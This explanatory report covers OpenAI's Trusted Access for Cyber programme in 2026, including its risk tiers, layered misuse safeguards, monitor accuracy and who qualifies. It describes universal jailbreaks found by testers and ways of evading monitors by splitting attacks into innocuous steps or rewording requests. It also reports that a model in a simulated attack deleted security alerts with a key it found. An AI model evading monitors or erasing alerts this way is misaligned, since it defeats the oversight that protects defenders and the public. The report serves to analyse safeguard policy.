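# OpenAI's expansion of Trusted Access for Cyber in April 2026

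## What was Trusted Access for Cyber before April 2026?

Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) is a programme in which OpenAI verifies customers' identities and gives those who defend computer systems access to AI models that decline fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI launched it as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. On 14 April, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most individuals in the pilot could already use GPT-5.3-Codex, and verification let them keep using it when their work triggered OpenAI's automated checks.

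### Dual-use requests

Defenders and attackers use the same methods, so security people call such work dual-use. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find the way in before a criminal does. The criminal runs the same scans and writes the same exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to gain access.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the post that opened the pilot, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from someone who plans to patch the flaws and report them responsibly, or from someone looking for a flaw to exploit. The word "my" doesn't help distinguish them, because a model cannot tell who owns the code it receives, and anyone can download open-source software.

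A case from December 2025 shows that, until a researcher reports a flaw, their steps can be the same as those of someone planning to sell it. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, was studying a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how he first asked an earlier model to read the patch and work out what it repaired, which failed. He then had the model set up a local test environment, reason about where an attacker might get in, and feed the software malformed input, a technique known as fuzzing. Within a week he had found new vulnerabilities, which he reported to the React team.

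OpenAI therefore sorts requests by how close they come to damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, sets out these categories:

- Low-risk dual use covers help with a plausible educational or legitimate purpose that could still support an attack if someone misused it.
- High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, and offensive tools aimed at well-protected systems, as long as nobody steals data or deploys malware.
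- Harmful actions are things like working malware, credential theft and data theft against other people's systems.

TAC exists for the high-risk dual-use category. OpenAI wanted professionals to have that help and strangers to have less of it.

### The High threshold

OpenAI moved from worrying about such requests to checking identities because of a rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. The framework was first published in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas, including cybersecurity. Its lower threshold is High and its upper threshold is Critical, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) explained. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model rated High until it has put safeguards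 in place, and the suggested safeguards include a trusted access programme, according to Goldman's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had described a High model as one that could develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

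In a December 2025 post, OpenAI said it expected its models to reach its High level of cyber capability soon. Their score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The post also promised a tiered trusted access programme. GPT-5.2-Codex, released on 18 December, still fell short of High because it was not consistent enough.

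GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's warning thresholds. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required advanced exploits, end-to-end automation and consistency, so it tied one benchmark to each requirement. On capture-the-flag challenges, the new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can repeatedly find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%. It improved most on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that the model must attack without step-by-step help, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. In one scenario, it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and then took the target data. OpenAI had not intended this route and later closed it.

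These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded once in sixteen tries, and the simulated networks had no defenders. OpenAI says that excelling on all three benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none. However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software, and saw it still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

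OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, though otherwise critical of the release, praised this decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, arguing that a model counts as High unless you know it isn't. That reasoning seems right, since the threshold is meant to get safeguards in place before harm occurs.

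The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law. It argued that OpenAI's framework also requires protections against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those protections only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long stretches. Mowshowitz found the wording clear and added that OpenAI had no adequate test for ruling out such autonomy. The second objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI had just treated "cannot rule out" as reason enough to act on cyber capability. The dispute does not bear directly on TAC, which deals with people who misuse a model.

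### The layers of protection

Against misuse, OpenAI built four layers around GPT-5.3-Codex, and TAC belongs to the last of them.

The first safeguard is safety training, in which OpenAI taught the model to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests and to refuse harmful actions. For high-risk dual-use requests, the model gives what OpenAI calls a "safe-complete", the most useful answer it can give without the dangerous part. These refusals are the model's own behaviour and depend on what it can infer from the conversation.

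The next safeguard is a monitor that runs outside the model and checks prompts, tool calls and answers. A fast classifier first flags material related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower reasoning model then places each flagged item in one of the risk categories and determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI can also use the result to send the request to a weaker model or to build a record on the account. This kind of monitor is a system-level safeguard, so it can affect a user even when the model itself did not refuse to help.

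OpenAI published the reasoning model's scores on a deliberately hard test set, made up of past attacks that had slipped through and cases on the border between low and high risk. The model caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. It caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers to users, and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Ordinary traffic contains a different mix of cases, so these figures do not show how often the system raises false alarms in normal use. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision in order to miss fewer dangerous cases, knowing that the system would sometimes block low-risk work.

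It still missed things. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that reliably get forbidden answers across many requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a single message that got through on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. Mowshowitz inferred from the six known jailbreaks that many more are unknown, and described the policy as a hope that inconvenience will keep skilled attackers away. OpenAI replies that someone who gets past the model must still avoid detection afterwards. An attacker can also do without a jailbreak by breaking a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI lists this among the remaining dangers and describes it as under-studied.

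That reply depends on the third layer, action against accounts. OpenAI adds up each account's risk over time, counts strikes, and sends some cases to human experts. It may warn the user, cut off the stronger cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that this is a coarse tool and that some of the most valuable uses of the model would probably trigger the monitor. It says this is why it started TAC on the same day as the model.

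The fourth layer is access based on trust. By default, anyone logged in could use the model's advanced cyber capabilities, subject to monitoring. Those who frequently used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity through TAC to keep using them. The other layers still applied to verified users, so a TAC member who kept asking for harmful actions could lose access. Goldman reported that at launch OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model automatically and at scale.

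### What honest users paid

When the monitor flagged a request, a different model often answered it. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI warned that requests with elevated cyber risk might go to the older GPT-5.2, and told users who thought the system had misjudged them to apply to TAC or report it with the "/feedback" command.

The effect of being rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 depended on the task. By OpenAI's figures, the models scored nearly the same on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, at 56.8% and 55.6% respectively. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.2%. Rerouting also gave attackers a weaker model, but GPT-5.2 still solved 67.7% of the capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

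In the pilot's first weeks, the switch could happen without notice. On 12 February a paying subscriber noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become slower and felt different. He turned on its logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. He posted the log to Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), and later added that the rerouting had come back even though he had verified his identity. His report alone is not enough to establish how common this was.

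A bug in OpenAI's systems caused some of February's rerouting by wrongly flagging people for cyber abuse and sending their work to the weaker model. OpenAI appears to have fixed it quickly, and most of those people needed to do nothing to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. By then the episode had turned some customers against the arrangement. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user accused the company of using false cybersecurity alarms to take back access. The thread also includes a notice that OpenAI planned to tell people inside Codex when it was rerouting them and to link them to TAC. For API customers, OpenAI might instead temporarily withdraw the model and return an error if suspicious traffic passed a set limit.

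False flags continued after the bug was fixed. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide from April 2026, collects complaints from people who were flagged while writing login code, handling browser cookies, parsing network protocols or tuning a machine-learning model. One was tidying up the user interface of his own program. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests, not just the suspect one. Because users chose whether to file these complaints, they are weak evidence of how common false flags were, but they are consistent with OpenAI's decision to tune the monitor to accept false alarms.

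The guide recommends that affected users ask Codex for a review of weaknesses "so we can fix them before release", rather than ask it to find vulnerabilities in a login module. This wording may well get better service for honest developers, but dishonest ones can use it just as easily, which is the argument for considering who is asking as well as what they ask.

### The pilot and its three routes

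An invite-only pilot preceded TAC. OpenAI announced it in December 2025 with GPT-5.2-Codex, for security professionals with a record of responsible disclosure and organizations with a clear professional use. OpenAI said such users ran into restrictions when imitating an attacker's behaviour, analysing malware, and stress-testing critical infrastructure. The February version kept an invite-only option and added two easier ways to get access.

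Individuals could verify their identity on the ChatGPT website through a largely automated check. Companies could ask their OpenAI representative for trusted access, which covered the whole team by default. Both routes reduced friction from the safeguards on existing models.

The third route was for security researchers and teams who needed models more capable or more permissive than that. They could only express interest and wait for an invitation. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the April announcement, describes this part of the pilot as a partnership with "a limited set of organizations". This route was the forerunner of the tier that received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

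OpenAI meant TAC to support a broad range of work, including penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker to test an organization's defences), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, studying how attackers evade detection, taking malware apart, and research on cryptography. Members could not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorization. Whether a task was permitted therefore depended largely on authorization, which is a fact outside the conversation. Verifying a tester's identity does not establish that the client has consented, so OpenAI relied on its usage policies and continued monitoring to address that gap.

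### The $10 million in credits

On the day it opened the pilot, OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of its models, to cyber defence. The credits went through the Cybersecurity Grant Program, which OpenAI had launched in 2023 with $1 million and which had a separate application from TAC. OpenAI wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Researchers who passed TAC's identity check got smoother access to the model but still paid to use it.

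In its April announcement, OpenAI confusingly wrote of "launching a $10M Cybersecurity Grant Program". The $10 million was new, but the programme already existed. The same post dates OpenAI's support through it to 2023.

OpenAI named the first four grant recipients on 16 April 2026 in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). It chose Socket and Semgrep for their work on the security of the software supply chain, meaning the outside packages that developers use to build their programs. One bad package can compromise every product that includes it. It chose Calif and Trail of Bits because they combine advanced AI models with human experts in vulnerability research. OpenAI did not say how much each would receive. In support of the grants, OpenAI argued that many organizations have no security team on duty around the clock to respond when a flaw becomes public.

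## What did OpenAI announce in April 2026, and how large was the expansion?

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) to thousands of individuals whose identities it had checked and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It added access tiers above the basic one and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to customers in the highest tiers. This model is a version of the general model GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI did not say how many people or teams already belonged to the programme, and its main posts about TAC gave no membership figure until September.

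### What changed on 14 April

Basic access changed little from February. Approved individuals and companies got existing models with fewer interruptions from the safeguards, for purposes such as security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. The new tiers were for members who would give OpenAI further proof that they worked as defenders. Those members could "express interest" in more access and request GPT-5.4-Cyber. Researchers in the pilot had also had to express interest and wait, but OpenAI now presented the stronger access as something any member could apply for.

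OpenAI did not list the tiers or say what each required. It referred to "the highest tiers", while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that a single top tier would receive the new model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, set out a clearer scheme in a table of three levels. The lowest is ordinary use, which needs no approval.

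The new model also reached people more slowly than the programme did. OpenAI first gave limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted, and told reporters that adding users would take time because it had to review and verify them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who had missed the February launch, called the announcement "difficult to follow", perhaps because it described the model's limited release and the much wider expansion of membership in the same few paragraphs.

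OpenAI said it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models" over the next few months. It then released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. GPT-5.4-Cyber was therefore partly a trial run that let OpenAI test how it admitted people, using a modified version of a model it had already released.

OpenAI also argued that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were already getting stronger results from existing models. They did this by giving the models more computing time and running them inside harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with tools and guide it through many steps. A rating describes a model as OpenAI tested it, and users may later find ways to get more out of it. The argument was a change of emphasis, since in February OpenAI had opened TAC on the day it first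 treated a model as High.

### The three principles

OpenAI said that three principles guided the programme, which it called democratized access, iterative deployment and ecosystem resilience.

OpenAI used "democratized access" to mean making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. It promised not to decide arbitrarily who gets access for legitimate work, but to use "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification and strong know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a company establishes who a customer is before serving them. It would automate these decisions over time. OpenAI wanted the tools to reach legitimate defenders "large and small", including those who protect critical infrastructure and public services.

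OpenAI's stated reason was that no one company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. In *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program with new GPT 5.4 Cyber*, CyberScoop took this to mean that OpenAI was wary of having too much influence over which industries took part.

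OpenAI still wrote the criteria and chose who received GPT-5.4-Cyber first. Identity verification can be objective, since two reviewers comparing the same passport and face should reach the same answer. Deciding whether somebody is a legitimate defender takes more judgement, and the announcement included no test for it, so anyone OpenAI turned away from a higher tier could not look up what they had failed to show. Two days later, OpenAI introduced the programme's first participants by their reputation, as firms "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership".

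OpenAI wrote that it still needed systems to validate users and their purposes "in more automated and more objective ways", so that it could rely less on manual decisions. Automated identity checks for individuals had existed since February. OpenAI had promised but not yet introduced automation for the higher tiers, and it gave no date for doing so.

OpenAI committed to iterative deployment, which meant releasing these systems carefully, learning from their use, and changing the models and safeguards in response. It said it would study the benefits and risks of each model separately and improve resistance to jailbreaks. By 16 April it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

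Customers' complaints also shaped the models. Axios reported that GPT-5.4-Cyber followed complaints from OpenAI's cyber partners about earlier models refusing dual-use questions. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to the persistent refusals researchers had met from GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both times, OpenAI made the new model refuse less, although it tightened the security rules for members' accounts over the same months. OpenAI did not state in the April announcement what evidence would lead it to narrow access again, so outsiders have little to hold the company to if the experiment goes badly.

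Ecosystem resilience meant helping the wider community of people who secure software. OpenAI committed to access routes, targeted grants, contributions to open-source security, and tools such as Codex Security, which monitors a codebase, checks suspected flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI wanted developers to get security advice while writing code, so that they would rely less on occasional audits.

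OpenAI gave the most numbers for this principle. It said that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch, and that free scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. These numbers describe a scanning product and a separate offer to open-source projects, so neither measures TAC. "Contributed to" also leaves open how many of the vulnerabilities developers would have found anyway.

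### Why OpenAI restricted the permissive models

OpenAI said its current safeguards reduced cyber risk enough to release its current models broadly. It expected "versions of these safeguards" to be enough for its next, more powerful models. Models deliberately made more permissive for security work, it said, would need "more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". Over the long term, it expected every model to need broader defences, because future systems would quickly surpass even the best existing specialized models.

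The distinction follows from how each model is protected. When OpenAI trains a model to be permissive, it deliberately weakens one layer of protection, the model's own refusals. It then has to rely more on choosing who may use the model and monitoring what they do with it.

This explains why OpenAI warned of limits on what it called "no-visibility uses". The main example was Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Many security teams have good reason to want ZDR, since their prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their own systems. But it leaves OpenAI with less evidence if a customer misuses the model. OpenAI had a similar worry about customers who use its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not be able to see who the user is or what the request is for.

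OpenAI restricted access according to how permissive a model was, and a more permissive model was not necessarily more capable. It released GPT-5.5 generally but limited the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller set of partners. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. On 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that was both more permissive and better at finding and patching flaws.

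The argument depends on how well the safeguards on general models hold. An outsider who jailbreaks GPT-5.4 gets some of what approved users get from GPT-5.4-Cyber, without any identity check. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were adequate but published no test results with that statement. Its February results for GPT-5.3-Codex were mixed and included six universal jailbreaks, but that is an earlier model, and OpenAI said it had refined its safeguards since.

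OpenAI also claimed only that the risk was low enough for broad release, which allows for some attackers getting through. It did not say how much misuse it would accept. The forecast about upcoming models is harder to defend than the claim about current ones, because an answer that gets past the same safeguards is more useful to an attacker when it comes from a stronger model. However, OpenAI's phrase "versions of" leaves it room to improve the safeguards.

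In the following months, OpenAI did as it had said it would, putting system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model that summer, and limiting GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users. Whether the safeguards were sufficient depends on what attackers managed to do with the general models.

### What "thousands" and "hundreds" meant

OpenAI wrote that it was scaling up the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which describes a target. Several reporters read it that way. Axios wrote that OpenAI "plans to expand" access to that many people and teams, provided they complete its checks, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the numbers as a target. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, wrote that the programme was growing "from a limited group" but did not give that group's size.

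The lack of a starting number makes the expansion harder to measure than the vagueness of "thousands" does. Growth to 3,000 people would triple the programme if 1,000 had already verified themselves by April, but it would be a thirtyfold increase if only 100 had. OpenAI also set no deadline and did not divide the total between the tiers, so nobody could later judge whether it had met its target for a given kind of access.

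News reports gave a starting number of users and a timetable, neither of which appears in OpenAI's own post. Metz reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI releases cyber model to limited group in race with Anthropic's Mythos* that hundreds of users would test the new model at first and that OpenAI would expand this to thousands "in the coming weeks". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* gave nearly the same schedule, starting with "a few hundred users", but it cites Bloomberg elsewhere, so it may not be independent confirmation.

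The reports also disagree about what would reach thousands. Metz says it was the group testing GPT-5.4-Cyber, while The Decoder says it was the programme. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, treats the whole expansion as access to the new model. OpenAI's wording best fits The Decoder's version, since it applied "thousands" to TAC and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers, so a person could belong to the expanded programme and never use the model.

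The number of teams also does not show how many people were included, because a company that joined TAC got access for its whole team by default. One team might be three people at a small software firm or several hundred at a bank, so the hundreds of teams could easily contain more people than the thousands of individuals. OpenAI did not define "critical software", which makes it hard to say which teams the target covered. CyberScoop reported the scale as "thousands of individuals and organizations", which merges the two categories and could give readers the impression that thousands of organizations were joining.

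OpenAI's next posts did not include TAC's total membership. On 16 April OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up to support the effort, but it did not say what share of the membership they made up. On 7 May it said it expected access "to broaden over time" as its checks improved. On 22 June it announced trusted-access partnerships with six countries and with institutions of the European Union. In the same post, it did give a usage figure for a related product, reporting that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Without membership figures, nobody outside the company could check TAC's growth in those months, though their absence is not evidence that the programme was small.

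### The September figure

OpenAI did not give a number until 3 September, when it wrote in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" were already using Daybreak. By then OpenAI offered trusted access under the name Daybreak, and companies applied through *Request Daybreak Access*, which had replaced its TAC form for enterprises.

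According to the statement, thousands of people were using the programme, in line with the order of magnitude OpenAI had named in April. The figure of 2,000 organizations is well above "hundreds", so OpenAI probably passed its target for teams. The statement does not show when the programme reached this size, so it cannot confirm the timetable of a few weeks that Bloomberg reported.

The April and September figures still cannot be subtracted from each other because OpenAI counted differently each time. In April it listed individual defenders separately from teams. In September it counted defenders across organizations and workspaces, which are shared accounts that groups use to access OpenAI's products. A freelance researcher who had verified alone might appear in the September count as a workspace, only as a defender, or not at all. OpenAI did not say whether a company with five workspaces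 counted once or five times.

If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, the average organization or workspace had fewer than five people using Daybreak, which seems low for a group that included cybersecurity companies, defence organizations and law enforcement. Perhaps most members gave access to only a few specialists, many of the workspaces were very small, or OpenAI was using "thousands" loosely for a much larger number.

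OpenAI was also counting a different group by September. Its April target for teams covered those defending critical software, while the September total covered every approved organization. OpenAI had launched partner programmes that let security vendors build its models into their own products, but it did not say whether the total included the vendors' customers.

Daybreak had consisted of two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models for common defensive work, such as reviewing a company's own code. Daybreak Red offers specialized models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for work such as building exploits. OpenAI's September figure combined the two tiers, so it does not show how many defenders had received the kind of permissive model that OpenAI introduced in April.

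## Who could qualify?

In April 2026, individuals and company teams could apply for the basic level of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC). They had to submit a further application for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI first offered the model to security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted.

### The routes in April

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that applicants still used the pilot's two routes, with individuals applying through the ChatGPT website and companies through an OpenAI representative. The individual route suited people without an employer, such as freelancers, students and volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI announced no requirement for individuals at this level beyond the identity check. The company route depended on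 having a contact at OpenAI, which a bank would have but a small clinic might not.

Existing members could express interest in a higher tier and request GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison pointed out that this required a separate Google Form, so passing the self-service identity check was not enough to get OpenAI's best security tools. Applicants also had to guess whether OpenAI would accept a professional certificate, a letter from an employer or a record of published vulnerability reports as proof that they were defenders.

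Members could also meet every requirement and still have to wait for the model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer it to "some participants" in TAC. OpenAI's phrase "vetted security vendors, organizations, and researchers" was broad, because almost any employer is an organization. Selection therefore depended on the vetting, which OpenAI did not describe. A later guide for developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, describes TAC as "a reviewed access program" and warns that neither verifying an identity nor holding the lower tier gives access to specialist models.

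Government agencies could not use these routes at first, but joined them within days. On 14 April OpenAI told reporters that it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies, though it was talking to them, according to Axios. A week later it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI was also working to give state governments access, and had begun briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

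### The names of 16 April

Two days after the announcement, OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined the effort:

- Banks and asset managers: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank.
- Security vendors: CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler.
- Technology companies: Cisco, Cloudflare, NVIDIA and Oracle. Cisco and Cloudflare also sell security products.

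Financial firms made up almost half of the 17 organizations on OpenAI's list. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that public institutions, nonprofits and small teams with few security resources also protect the systems people rely on, but none of the 17 was a public institution or a nonprofit, and none ran a hospital or a water supply. This is weak evidence of whom OpenAI would turn away, because large companies are the easiest applicants to identify and make good publicity. Still, most of the applicants OpenAI could present within two days already had big security departments.

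OpenAI said these companies had "signed up to support these efforts", which doesn't show that each of them had GPT-5.4-Cyber. A company might have joined at the basic level, asked for the new model and not yet received it, or agreed to share what it learned. Some companies did have the model by 22 April. Axios reported that most of them were using it to look for exploitable flaws in their own internal systems, but did not name them.

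OpenAI was clearer about the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which test AI models and report on the risks. They had received the model to evaluate it, not to defend a network, so their access doesn't show who counted as a defender. Evaluators also need to do things that would get an ordinary member into trouble, such as trying to break the safeguards, as the UK institute had done with GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference in purpose probably explains how OpenAI could give the model to CAISI, part of the US government, in the same week that it told reporters it was not offering the model to US agencies.

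### The published criteria

When OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, its only examples were identity and know-your-customer checks. It also said that access should depend on who was using a model and how, but did not say what else it would consider.

By June 2026, OpenAI had published a fuller account in its help centre, which limited members to working on systems, applications, accounts, networks or data that they owned, operated or had explicit authorization to test. Like the identity check, this rule dated from the February pilot, in which OpenAI had prohibited "unauthorized testing". In the June text, OpenAI also counted work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse.

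OpenAI then listed four factors that it used to decide what access an applicant would get:

- identity and trust verification
- risk considerations
- the intended use
- the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem.

OpenAI was still using the same four in November.

Identity fits the April promise best, because a reviewer can check a person against a document. Authorization is also a matter of fact, which a signed contract or a company's published testing rules can prove. But OpenAI approves a member only once, and the member may then work on dozens of systems, including some not mentioned in the application. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in May, when it wrote that wider access would require stronger confidence about which systems a user was targeting and whether the work was authorized.

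Intended use is a partly objective criterion. In its May post, OpenAI matched kinds of work to levels of access. Code review and malware analysis belonged with GPT-5.5 under TAC, while red teaming and penetration testing could justify GPT-5.5-Cyber. A reviewer can check an application against these categories but has to rely on the applicant's description of the work.

The other two factors require judgement. OpenAI did not say whether "risk considerations" referred to an applicant's country, line of business, security or intended tasks. Two careful reviewers could therefore follow the rules and still disagree about whether a little-known consultancy is riskier than a bank.

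The ecosystem factor is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in April that it was not appropriate for anyone to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A vendor whose product protects thousands of companies strengthens the ecosystem much more than a hospital that secures only its own network, however legitimate the hospital's work is. If OpenAI gives the factor much weight, a hospital seeking the means to defend itself ranks below the vendor for a reason unrelated to whether it can be trusted.

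In OpenAI's defence, it uses the factors to set "the benefits available" to an applicant, so a low score on one of them may reduce access rather than lead to rejection. A permissive model is also more dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a reason to begin with the users whose work protects the most people. OpenAI could also argue that a detailed test would teach impostors how to pass it. That is a fair reason not to explain how it assesses risk, but a weaker one for the ecosystem factor, because a public record of fixed vulnerabilities is difficult to fake. OpenAI already asked for such a record in its grant programme and could have published something similar for the higher tiers.

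OpenAI largely kept its promise of objective criteria for verifying applicants' identities, but not for deciding how much access they should get. Applicants also had little means of finding out why verification had failed. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting advice from November, its support staff could not override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

### Exclusions OpenAI documented later

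Under the June text, members already could not resell their access, build it into a product or pass outside customers' requests through it. A contract with OpenAI or a purchase from it could not guarantee approval. By November OpenAI had renamed the access tiers Daybreak and also offered them through Amazon's cloud service, where customers still needed OpenAI's approval.

The ban on outside users follows from how the programme works, since OpenAI checks the member and not the member's own customers.

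OpenAI's November help pages list further limits for individuals, who had to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and meet stricter account-security rules than in April. Daybreak was also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI's troubleshooting advice did not name. These criteria are objective in the sense OpenAI promised, because anyone can check an age or a subscription. But they exclude some legitimate defenders, such as a 17-year-old with a long record of valid vulnerability reports or an experienced researcher in an unsupported region.

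### A freelance bug hunter

Bug hunters look for flaws in other companies' software and report them for a reward called a bounty. Companies that pay bounties normally publish a scope, which states which systems outsiders may test and how. In April, a freelance bug hunter could verify their identity on the ChatGPT website and, if approved, use existing models with fewer interruptions. They could then request GPT-5.4-Cyber, and they had some chance of getting it because OpenAI had named researchers among the model's first users.

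A bug hunter who stays within a bounty program's published scope has better evidence of authorization than many applicants. But they couldn't know how OpenAI would judge them for the higher tier. Freelancers have no employer to cite, only their bug reports, and OpenAI did not say in April whether it would count those.

The basic level could be difficult to get too. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi described being a certified bug hunter who worked strictly within authorized scopes and whose identity check kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that the check had worked on an Apple device after problems on Windows and Android, so the cause may have been technical. One thread cannot show how often this happened, but it does show that a person could fit OpenAI's description of a defender and still be stuck at the first step. In another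 forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff explains that even a completed identity check and a paid plan do not confirm that OpenAI has approved access.

Freelancers' chances of getting a specialized model fell during the year. By November, individuals could apply only for Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, though OpenAI noted that a few had more access as exceptions.

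### A hospital's small security team

A hospital with three security staff could request access for the whole team through its OpenAI representative. If it had no representative, each person could verify individually, but the hospital would depend on their separate accounts.

In April, OpenAI promised to reach small defenders as well as large ones. At the Washington event, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that its approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools. His example is not evidence that small public services would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, the more permissive model, because a water utility could benefit from OpenAI's general model instead.

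GPT-5.4-Cyber would have been useful to the hospital because it could help analyse compiled software without the source code. Hospitals depend on scanners, pumps and monitors whose source code they do not have. Under the June rules, the hospital could examine a device it owned or operated, although its agreement with the manufacturer might forbid taking the software apart.

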